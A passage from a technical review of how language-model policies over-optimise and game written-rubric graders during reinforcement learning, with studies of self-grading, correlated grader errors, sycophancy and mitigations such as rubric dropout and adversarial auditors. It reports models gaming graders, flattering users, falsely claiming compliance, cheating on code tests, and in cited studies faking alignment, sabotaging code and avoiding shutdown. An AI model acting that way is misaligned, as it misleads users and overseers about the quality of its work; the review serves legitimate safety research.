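Wang could check the policies' answers against known solutions, which Liu and colleagues could not do for open-ended requests. For such requests, a falling reference score is useful evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rising score could mean either that the policy has improved or that it has found a mistake both graders make. This ambiguity is worst when the training grader learned from the reference grader, and checking with another grader may not remove it. The Llama policies also misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in Liu and colleagues' training runs but comes from the same company as the reference grader.

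Shared mistakes are common even when no policy is looking for them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes graders that overrated less accurate models because they agreed with those models' wrong answers. If $n$ graders have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent graders that would carry as much information:

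$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten graders, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to fewer than five. The correlation was stronger among the accurate frontier models, including those from different providers, so choosing the best available graders for a panel may make their agreement less informative. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine graders, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case in the whole test.

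Training can increase the share of wrong answers that different graders all accept. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a Qwen3 model grade its own answers to GSM8K problems and trained it to produce answers it would accept. The model had to answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy near 20 per cent. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, with no gain in accuracy. Llama and Gemma graders not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers. A panel that required all three graders to agree accepted 44 per cent of wrong answers before training and 65 per cent afterwards, averaged over three runs.

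Mistakes do not always carry over so well between graders. Wang showed a Llama grader wrong answers that had fooled Qwen2.5 graders. The answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 grader hardly fooled the Llama grader, but those that had fooled the larger ones did so to some extent. A second grader may therefore catch crude exploits but miss those that fooled a better grader.

Zhou's results also suggest that the kind of reasoning matters. A grader told to work out the answer for itself while checking the response still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2 per cent, even though it could see the response throughout. This method requires a grader that can solve the problem and a final answer that a program can match, and most conversations have no such answer.

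## Written-principle graders in the training of released models

Several AI companies train the models they release against graders that read written criteria. Their technical reports explain how the graders work but give much less information about how often the policy exploited them.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek has long built its graders from the models they grade. It trained the reward model for DeepSeek-V3 from an earlier stage of the same model. The preference data paired each reward with the reasoning behind it, which *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) presents as a way to reduce reward hacking. By the time of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company had dropped scalar reward models. For tasks that a program cannot easily check, it now prepares training data with rubrics and has a generative reward model grade the responses.

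DeepSeek's report confirms secondary accounts that the policy grades its own responses. Reinforcement learning trains a single network to both write and grade them. According to DeepSeek, this makes the scoring highly robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations.

The company's description of the grader gives no figures to support that claim. It also leaves out the rubrics, the number of annotations and the reward the network receives for grading well. It does not say whether DeepSeek used the training method that Liu and colleagues devised for DeepSeek-GRM.

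The grader influences the released model only indirectly. DeepSeek trains separate specialists for areas such as maths, coding and instruction following, then merges more than ten of them into one model by distillation. The new model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists $\pi_{E_i}$ give to each token, with a weight $w_i$ for each specialist:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

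This stage uses no grader, so it creates no new opportunity to exploit one. But the formula trains the model to copy everything a specialist does, including any habits the specialist learned that exploit its own grader.

*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that compares its own responses in pairs and ranks them. Moonshot first used a mixture of public and in-house preference data to teach the model to judge. The model then grades against general rubrics that express the company's values, prescriptive rubrics that ban particular tricks, and rubrics that human annotators wrote for specific kinds of instruction. It may weigh a rubric against its own judgment unless Moonshot has made that rubric mandatory, so the rubrics alone are not enough to predict a ranking.

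The general rubrics reward clear and relevant answers, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Under the two published prescriptive rubrics, a response must not open with a compliment to the user or explain why it is good. For prompts with complex instructions, Moonshot added a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

Moonshot also acknowledges that its rules may make the model sound more certain than it should, because they penalise disclaimers and hedging and reward a single clear answer. If a customer asks when a refund will arrive and the assistant has no date, the grader could score "by Friday" above an honest "I can't tell from here". Moonshot attributes the ban on hedging to its prescriptive rubrics, but neither of the published ones contains it, so the published list may be incomplete.

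*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends this kind of grading from chat to agents that write code, search the web or produce documents and other artefacts. In these settings, the graders supplement rewards from checkable results by judging qualities such as the level of detail and the appearance of the finished work. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different tasks, to limit reward hacking and keep the policy from overfitting to one set of preferences. The report does not identify the grading model or give the wording of the rubrics.

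### Zhipu, OpenAI and Anthropic

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu, divides the goals of general training into basic correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks, such as translation and role-play. Correctness comes first because a polished reply can still mislead the user. Zhipu used more specific criteria for role-play, including creativity and consistency over a long dialogue, to filter examples for the model to imitate, but the paper does not describe these criteria as rewards.

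Zhipu combines rewards from rules, outcome reward models (which score a finished response) and generative reward models. It considers outcome models efficient and consistent but easier to exploit, and generative ones more robust but noisier. Zhipu gives no measurements for this comparison, and policies in the controlled studies described earlier exploited generative graders too. Zhipu also found that training only on model-written responses tends to produce verbose, formulaic text, so it added responses by human experts as examples of good style.

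OpenAI described a different use of written rules in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), a paper about its reasoning models. It first had a model answer prompts with the relevant safety rules included. A grader with access to the rules selected the best answers, and OpenAI trained the model to reproduce them and the reasoning behind them without the rules in its prompt. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the grader could again read the rules, but OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from it. Rewarding the reasoning directly could have taught the model to write reasoning that only looked compliant. Shan and Shao group this method with Constitutional AI because both apply a fixed set of principles to every request.

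Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company says it uses the document at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to create training data, including example responses and rankings of responses. Those rankings resemble the labels in Constitutional AI. Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether the rankings are used to train a separate reward model or serve directly as rewards, so outsiders cannot tell how heavily training optimises the policy against them.

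### Letting a model grade itself

The main argument for self-grading is that the grader improves with the policy. A fixed grader can fall behind, as it did when Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model that became better at maths than its grader. With self-grading, developers also don't need to develop a second model of similar ability.

The main argument against using a model as its own grader is that it may not recognise its own mistakes. Suppose it has learned that refunds take three days, when the correct figure is 14. It writes eight replies, of which six give three days and two give 14. As the grader, it gives the six a reward of 1 and the two a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO therefore assigns the wrong replies an advantage of 0.58 and the correct ones an advantage of −1.73, so training makes the correct answer rarer.

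In Zhou's experiment, described in the previous section, the model similarly accepted more of its own answers but became no more accurate.

Moonshot tries to prevent this by continually training K2's judging ability on tasks with checkable answers, and expects the improvement to carry over to subjective tasks. This should help most with mistakes of fact or logic. It is less clear that practice at recognising correct maths answers improves a model's judgment of tone or tact. In Nvidia's experiments with *RLBFF*, for example, a grader that reasoned in writing was better at judging correctness but worse at judging qualities such as clarity.

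A grader that changes during training also makes the reward harder to interpret. If the average score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the responses may have improved or the grader may have become more lenient. K2's pairwise comparisons avoid part of this problem, because leniency towards every response does not change their order, although a growing preference for one style still would. Shan and Shao write that systems in which the criteria and the policy change together can adapt as the policy improves, but risk feedback loops and gradual drift in the criteria.

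Using a separate model as the grader does not necessarily prevent over-optimisation. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older model from the same developer, Alibaba, to grade tasks that had a reference answer. For tasks without one, Alibaba used a scalar reward model trained on human preferences. Zhao and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a separate grader, in the run that collapsed into near-empty answers. Qwen3 did not necessarily learn the same exploit, since Alibaba's prompts and other rewards may have prevented it.

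A direct test of self-grading would train copies of one policy with different graders, namely the policy itself, a frozen copy of it, and an equally capable model from another family, then have people judge the results. DeepSeek and Moonshot include no such comparison in their descriptions of self-grading. Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall on a public leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 blind votes. The ranking is evidence that people liked the finished model, but it doesn't separate the effect of self-grading from that of the rest of the training.

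### Flattery and self-praise

Moonshot's two published bans match habits that another team found in its own training. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), from researchers at Ant Group and elsewhere, describes policies that earned higher rubric scores by opening with praise for the user's question or adding a favourable assessment of their own answer. The team wrote an extra rubric to penalise both habits.

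The match suggests that rubric graders are prone to reward both praise and self-assessment, though neither team sampled possible exploits at random. Both are easy to notice in training samples. A reply that meets only half of a compound criterion is much harder to spot, so developers may write fewer rules against it.

The best-known case of flattery in a released model had a different cause. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it validated doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

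In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and agreement with its Model Spec, a document of rules for model behaviour. An update in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

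A small calculation shows how an added signal can reverse a preference. Suppose the original reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight $w$ and the original reward has weight $1-w$, the honest reply's lead is

$$0.2(1-w)-0.4w = 0.2-0.6w$$

The flattering reply wins once $w$ exceeds one third, even though the original grader is no less accurate than before. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

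The GPT-4o case is weak evidence about graders that read principles, because the signal OpenAI singled out came from users. It is more useful as evidence about testing, since OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off and the pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

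### Agreement that did not hold up

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an engineering report of September 2026, describes several months of using language-model graders to improve prompts for real work. In one project, a grader read code and rated its quality on a five-point scale. An automated process repeatedly rewrote the grader's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. With the final instructions, the grader's ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 80 per cent of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but for only 51.9 per cent of all 54.

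Those percentages correspond to 12 of 15 directories and 28 of 54. If the 15 are part of the 54, as the description implies, the grader matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41 per cent, which is a larger fall than the one reported.

However, the fall partly reflects disagreement with a language model rather than with people. Senior engineers rated only the 15 directories. A language model calibrated against their ratings labelled the other 39, so some of the disagreements may be that model's mistakes. Wahi, who wrote the report, acknowledges that this puts a language model in the role the report warns against.

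The table shows how agreement changed over six versions of the instructions. The counts of exact matches were calculated from the published percentages, and the last column gives the average distance from the reference rating.

| Version | Exact matches (of 54) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| Score limits for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
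| Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| Score limits for faulty user-interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| Explanation before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewording a rubric does little, and that having the grader write an explanation before giving a score helps. The smaller average error supports the second point, but the last version matched only three more of the 54 directories than the first, which is too few to show that the order of the output matters more than the wording.

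Some of the remaining errors were serious. The grader scored one program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert scored it 1 because it would run out of memory under sustained load. In another case, the grader praised code as defensive when it silently discarded every error.

Other failures came from the software and data used with the grader. One automated rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software could not read the grader's resulting output, so it gave every item a default rating of 3. Because 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the original ratings were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt. In a contract-review project, a data error marked a correct warning about missing tax clauses as a mistake, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules. A better grader would not have prevented either failure.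 All these cases involved changes to prompts, so they do not show how fast a policy in training would exploit the same flaws.

### From gaming graders to other misconduct

A model that learns to game its grader might also become less honest in other situations. There is experimental evidence for this, but little of it comes from training against language-model graders.

The closest study is *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), which fine-tuned several models to imitate more than 1,000 examples of responses that game a stated method of evaluation on harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then gamed new evaluations and preferred less knowledgeable graders. In unrelated conversations, GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, gave users dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down.

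Many of the examples involved natural language, so the result is relevant to dialogue. But the models copied exploits that the researchers had written. A policy that starts giving long answers because its rubric favours them may not learn anything comparable. The examples are obvious attempts to satisfy an evaluation's wording rather than its purpose, whereas many of the exploits described earlier look like ordinary, if poor, answers.

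The strongest evidence from reinforcement learning concerns code tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to them. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to pretend to share its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code. Safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well there, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent, which a check limited to conversation would have missed.

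A program decided whether those solutions passed. To defeat such a test, a model often has to do something plainly illicit, such as ending the program before the tests run, whereas exploiting a rubric may require only an extra paragraph. If the spread depends on the model treating its behaviour as cheating, as the Anthropic study suggests, many rubric exploits could contribute less to it than their effect on quality implies. Self-praise and false claims of compliance seem more worrying, because they misrepresent the work.

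In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) found a possible link between cheating on programming tests and reward hacking in natural-language tasks. They studied 103 long transcripts in which Qwen3.5-27B faced programming tasks with deliberately faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. The model cheated in 42 of them. They compared its internal activations when it planned to cheat with those when it declined, and used the difference to steer it away from cheating. The same adjustment also reduced reward hacking in natural-language tasks.

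This suggests that cheating on code tests and gaming natural-language tasks share some internal features. It does not show that learning one causes the other, since Meek and colleagues did not train the model to do either. Their labels also came from another language model, GLM-5, which agreed well but imperfectly with human annotations (F1 score of 0.784).

Reward hacking has already had consequences outside the laboratory. A group of AI agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Citing the evaluator METR, Meek and colleagues attribute the intrusion largely to misconfigured training environments that the agents had exploited for reward. Like the Anthropic experiment, the incident is evidence about faulty environments, not about graders that use written principles. To learn whether such graders carry the same risk, researchers would have to train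 a policy against one until it found exploits by itself, then test it for dishonesty and sabotage on unrelated tasks.

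## Ways to reduce and detect over-optimisation

Developers can try to prevent over-optimisation by changing the rules, the grader or the optimiser. They can also watch for it and stop training in time. Earlier sections covered two changes to the rules: setting the principles before the grader reads the answers, and using excellent responses to refine rubrics.

### Leaving out criteria at random

A policy can learn to exploit a criterion that counts at every training step. For example, if thousands of rubrics reward answers for being "well organised", the policy can earn that credit by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the scored criteria less predictable by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The grader already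 judges the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no grading computation.

Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and $d_k$ the amount by which a response beats its group's average on that criterion. If each criterion has a probability $f$ of being left out, the response's lead has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k w_k d_k, \qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 d_k^2$$

With $f=0.5$, a response that leads by 4 points on the full rubric leads by 2 on average. The standard deviation of that lead is 2 if it comes entirely from one criterion, but only 1 if it comes equally from four. A trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion therefore gives a noisier training signal than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation. The intuition also suggests a limit, because a trick that satisfies many criteria at once, such as writing a very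 long answer, still gives a steady signal.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy on different benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The reference grader costs 20 times as much per token, so they used it only for these checks.

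Researchers have tracked two signs of over-optimisation. The proxy-reference gap is the training grader's score minus the reference grader's score for the same responses. The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the training grader accepts but the reference grader rejects. For example, if the training grader accepts eight of ten criteria and the reference grader rejects three of those eight, the overclaim fraction is three out of ten, or 30 per cent.

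Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's reference score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training grader climbed to 72 per cent. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. The table shows results for this policy size, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late | Medicine: overclaim | Science: peak | Science: late | Science: overclaim |
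|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. In medicine, the score peaked at almost the same level with and without dropout, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked about as well. Dropout is most useful when developers cannot tell where the peak is.

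The medical gains could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of these dropout settings, 50 per cent dropout with the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. Its late score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. These two runs with the same settings differed by more than any gain from dropout in medicine. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest science policy are harder to attribute to chance.

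Rubrics often state the same requirement several times in different words. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit. They report improvements of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. But the largest improvement comes from the repeated medical setting, where the other pair of runs favours ordinary dropout by 1.1 points.

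Leaving out 60 per cent of the criteria lowered the medical score slightly, presumably because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to criteria on which the policy's responses currently differ lowered it further, to 27.0. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting puts the most pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

### Checking facts with a program

Dropout does not correct the grader's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* reduces the number of judgments a language model has to make. If a criterion has a definite answer, the model only extracts a value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. For the criterion "gives the refund deadline as 14 days", the model would extract the deadline from the reply, and the program would check whether it was 14 days.

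The method withholds the correct value from the extracting model, which might otherwise copy it instead of reading the response. The method was built for questions about images, and it also withholds the image, because a grader with access to it might work out the answer itself and give credit for something the response never states. A language model still judges criteria that need interpretation.

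To test these precautions, the researchers wrote 1,000 bad responses, such as ones with no final answer or with text designed to fool the grader. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the grader wrongly gave credit.

| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Designed to fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
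| Nothing hidden | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No checking program | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changed, so a standard test would have missed the benefit. Responses designed to fool the grader still received undeserved credit on 21.4 per cent of the criteria checked by a program and 13.7 per cent of those judged by a language model. These error rates are high for a grader that a policy will optimise against. The program compares values correctly, but the model can still extract a value that is not in the response.

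Policies trained with the method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 image benchmarks than policies rewarded only for a correct final answer. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the checking program, because the rubrics also rewarded intermediate steps. About 61 per cent of the criteria used to train the grader were suitable for a program to check, but dialogue would probably benefit less because few programs could check whether a reply is tactful or answers the user's real concern.

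### Criteria that change during training

Developers can also revise the rules as the policy changes. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that searches the web and writes long research answers. For each question, a language model writes criteria after an initial search, and these apply throughout training. At every step, the rubric-writing model also reads the policy's latest responses and proposes new criteria. Some reward useful information that the existing criteria missed, and others penalise bad habits. One such habit was copying retrieved text word for word, which raises the score for accurate citation.

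To limit computation, the method discards added criteria on which all responses score the same and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. Without the changing criteria, average performance on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the difference grew as training continued. The starting criteria also mattered: in a shorter experiment, using one general rubric for all questions left the average almost unchanged at 54.8, while search-based rubrics raised it to 56.7.

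These are benchmark gains, and Shao and colleagues did not measure how much reward hacking the new criteria prevented. They also found that a higher training reward did not always mean better results on other tests. The reward is harder to interpret when the criteria change, as it is when the grader changes. The rubric writer reads the responses before adding criteria, which creates some risk of principle drift, though all responses to a question are graded against the same criteria and the original ones never change.

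*RuACT* (2026) deals with criteria that no longer give the policy a training signal. If all eight responses to a prompt meet a criterion, or all eight fail it, the criterion cannot affect their order under GRPO. During the training of a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics, 35.7 per cent of the criteria were met by every response and 25.2 per cent by none.

When every response fails a criterion, *RuACT* adds that criterion to the prompt as a hint. This raised the success rate on a sample of such criteria from 1.1 to 91.3 per cent, so the policy could usually produce the behaviour but rarely did so without the hint. If a hinted response earns a higher total reward than every response generated without the hint, training teaches the policy to behave similarly without it. When every response meets a criterion, a language model divides it into finer criteria that share its weight. For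 example, "explains the refund deadline" might become "gives the number of days" and "says when the period starts".

The method raised the average score on four medical and science benchmarks from 56.5 per cent with ordinary GRPO to 59.1 per cent. Finer criteria also raised agreement between the order of the rewards and an independent judge's ranking from 57.7 to 60.8 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the finer verdicts, the rewards still separated more responses than before, but agreement fell to 53.6 per cent, so more distinctions between responses are useful only if they reflect quality.

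*RuACT* recovers lost training signal and does not directly address reward hacking. It could make gaps in a rubric more harmful, because it trains the policy harder to satisfy criteria the policy would otherwise have ignored. The trained policy did score higher than the starting model on both turns of MT-Bench, so by that measure the medical training did not damage its general chat ability.

### Giving credit only for content that is present

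*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) addresses cases where a grader gives credit for something the response does not contain. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the assistant to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

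Fan and Yoon found that deleting the content a criterion required changed graders' verdicts much less than it should have. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content required by one criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion 82.0 per cent of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and kept the required content, the graders gave credit 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of the time, respectively.

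In their remedy, the grader gives three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content. The response's credit for the criterion is the lowest of the three. Scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 would earn 0.1, so a high score for satisfying the criterion cannot make up for missing content.

As a further check on most tasks, a small language model is given only the policy's response and answers multiple-choice questions about facts the response should contain. Fan and Yoon also pair each training prompt with one that differs in a single relevant fact, such as the patient's age. A generic answer that ignores this fact is then less likely to score well on both prompts.

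Between stages of training, the method gives more weight to the types of criteria the policy fails most often and rewrites ambiguous criteria. It accepts a rewrite only if the grader then agrees more closely with a reference panel and a separate review finds that the meaning is unchanged. During training on HealthBench conversations, the method changed 45 per cent of the criteria at least once.

MetaRubric raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard to 13.0, from 10.6 with ordinary GRPO. Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, reached 13.3 without any of MetaRubric's additions, but MetaRubric scored higher on most other tests. Removing the evidence checks lowered MetaRubric's HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points, and freezing the criteria and weights lowered it by 3.2. Each result comes from one run, and the final scores do not measure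 how much undeserved credit the checks removed.

### Training an opponent to find the grader's flaws

Rules can only penalise exploits that people or models have detected. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for exploits by training two models against each other. One, the Hacker, is trained to get high scores from a fixed scalar reward model. The other, the Auditor, uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good.

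The Auditor trains on responses that people preferred as good examples and on the Hacker's responses as bad ones. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good, so Beigi and colleagues use as bad examples only those that outscore the preferred response and differ from the rejected one in an unusual way inside the reward model. The Hacker earns extra reward when the Auditor fails to flag its exploits, and the Auditor keeps training on new exploits and on old ones that it still misses.

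Ordinary policy training follows, with the Auditor now fixed. If $R$ is the reward model's score and $A$ is the Auditor's estimate, the policy receives

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\,A^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the severity. With $\gamma=2$, a good response with $R=0.9$ and $A=0.89$ keeps a reward of 0.71, while an exploit with the same score and $A=0.21$ gets 0.04. The formula suits positive rewards. A negative one would move closer to zero, so the policy would benefit from being flagged.

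The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Separate runs tested sycophancy, length and cheating on code tests. The retrained reward model learned from the Hacker's responses but had no Auditor.

| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Cheating on code tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 |
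| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7 |
| PPO with retrained reward model | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 |
| PPO with Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 |

The Auditor removed most of the increase in sycophancy and kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. It also worked partly across tasks. When trained only on length, it reduced sycophancy from 72.4 to 42.1 per cent in another test, but Auditors trained on dialogue were much worse at recognising cheating on code.

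Beigi and colleagues tested the method only on scalar reward models, so their results do not establish how well it would protect a grader that reads written principles. Such a grader also has internal activations, but developers using a commercial grader usually cannot read them. The Auditor stays fixed during the final training, so a longer run could give the policy time to find responses that the Auditor misclassifies.

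In debate, a second model typically points out mistakes in the policy's answer before the grader decides. The grader then judges a specific objection, which may be easier than finding the mistake unaided. Kenton and colleagues conclude from their experiments on maths problems that training with debate reduces reward hacking.

Debate is well suited to maths because an opponent can point to the exact line that contains an error. In dialogue, an opponent might object that a reply is cold or too long, and a persuasive opponent could make that objection to a good reply. Debate therefore depends on true objections being easier to defend than false ones.

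### Removing one bias can strengthen another

When a developer penalises length because a grader favours long answers, the policy may exploit a different bias instead, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a scalar reward model, with four runs without a length penalty and four at each of two penalty strengths. The penalty subtracted an amount proportional to the length of each response from its reward.

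| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty had left both unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. A developer who tested knowledge only with multiple-choice questions would have missed it, because accuracy on those stayed the same.

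Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score confident answers highly. This fits the results, but shorter answers may also have lowered accuracy directly, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The measured rise in confidence is small compared with the 15-point fall in accuracy.

A common correction estimates how strongly the reward depends on length in a fixed set of responses, then subtracts the estimated effect. This removes the dependence on length in that set, so checking the correction on the same responses doesn't test whether it will hold after training. The trained policy writes different responses, in which length and confidence may be related differently.

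The researchers prove that no score calculated only from a fixed test set can reliably show whether a correction improves the policy or just replaces one bias with another, even if the true quality of every response in the set is known. In their proof, the reward, the correction and the test results stay the same, and only the starting policy varies. Depending on that policy, training can remove the bias cleanly, replace it with another, or lower quality by correcting too much. To distinguish these outcomes, developers have to train policies with and without the correction, then compare their quality and other habits.

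Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another. Twelve reported better responses after optimisation but had not checked for a stated list of other biases.

The theory applies to any numerical reward, including one from a written rubric, but the experiment used a scalar model and single replies. Related results suggest that rubric graders have the same problem. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit of a language-model grader, the policy soon adopted another. Adding a criterion against flattery or self-praise could have the same effect. Rubric Dropout and the Auditor are less prone to this problem because they do not target one known habit, but developers would still need to check for new ones.

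### Limiting the optimiser

A KL penalty restricts how far the policy moves without identifying which changes are bad. Suppose the starting policy uses a certain habit in 5 per cent of its replies, and the grader gives it an extra 0.05 reward. If the policy can change nothing else, the best share of replies with the habit under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is

$$\frac{0.05\,e^{0.05/\beta}}{0.05\,e^{0.05/\beta}+0.95}$$

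This is 8 per cent when $\beta$ is 0.1, 89 per cent when it is 0.01, and almost 100 per cent when it is 0.001. The calculation leaves out GRPO's rescaling of rewards. The result is the same for a good habit that adds 0.05 to the reward, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the exploit would also suppress that habit.

In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty reduced sycophancy by 13.8 points but also lowered helpfulness by 9.1 points. On coding problems, it reduced cheating by 13.2 points and lowered the share solved by 2.3 points.

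Other studies found that KL penalties gave little or no protection. With language-model graders, the penalties did not stop reference scores from falling in Liu, Yu and colleagues' runs or prevent the collapse in Zhao and colleagues' run. Lamparth and colleagues used a penalty of 0.02 throughout, and the policy still became overconfident. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* left the penalty out but did not test what difference this made.

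A penalty for moving away from the starting model may fail because exploits can be close to what that model already does. For example, a chat model already writes disclaimers and lists, so adding more of them requires only a modest change. The penalty works better against strange text that the starting model would almost never write.

Gradient regularisation penalises steep gradients, which steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. This could discourage exploits that depend on precise wording. It is less clear whether it would protect against a habit such as writing long answers, which a policy can do with many different wordings.

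### Detecting the decline

With all of these remedies, it is still necessary to know when to stop training. The most direct method is to have a reference grader regularly score the policy, without using those scores as the reward. Yang and colleagues look for a reference score that falls while the training score rises, a pattern that a constant difference in strictness between the two graders cannot produce. They ignore the size of the gap between the scores, because a strict reference grader will give lower scores even to good responses.

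The method can still miss exploits that deceive both graders, as happened with Liu, Yu and colleagues' reasoning graders. Choosing a reference grader from another company, as Yang and colleagues did, may make this less likely. When both graders apply the same rubric, the method also misses whatever the rubric omits, so developers need additional comparisons without the rubric, like those Mahmoud and colleagues made.

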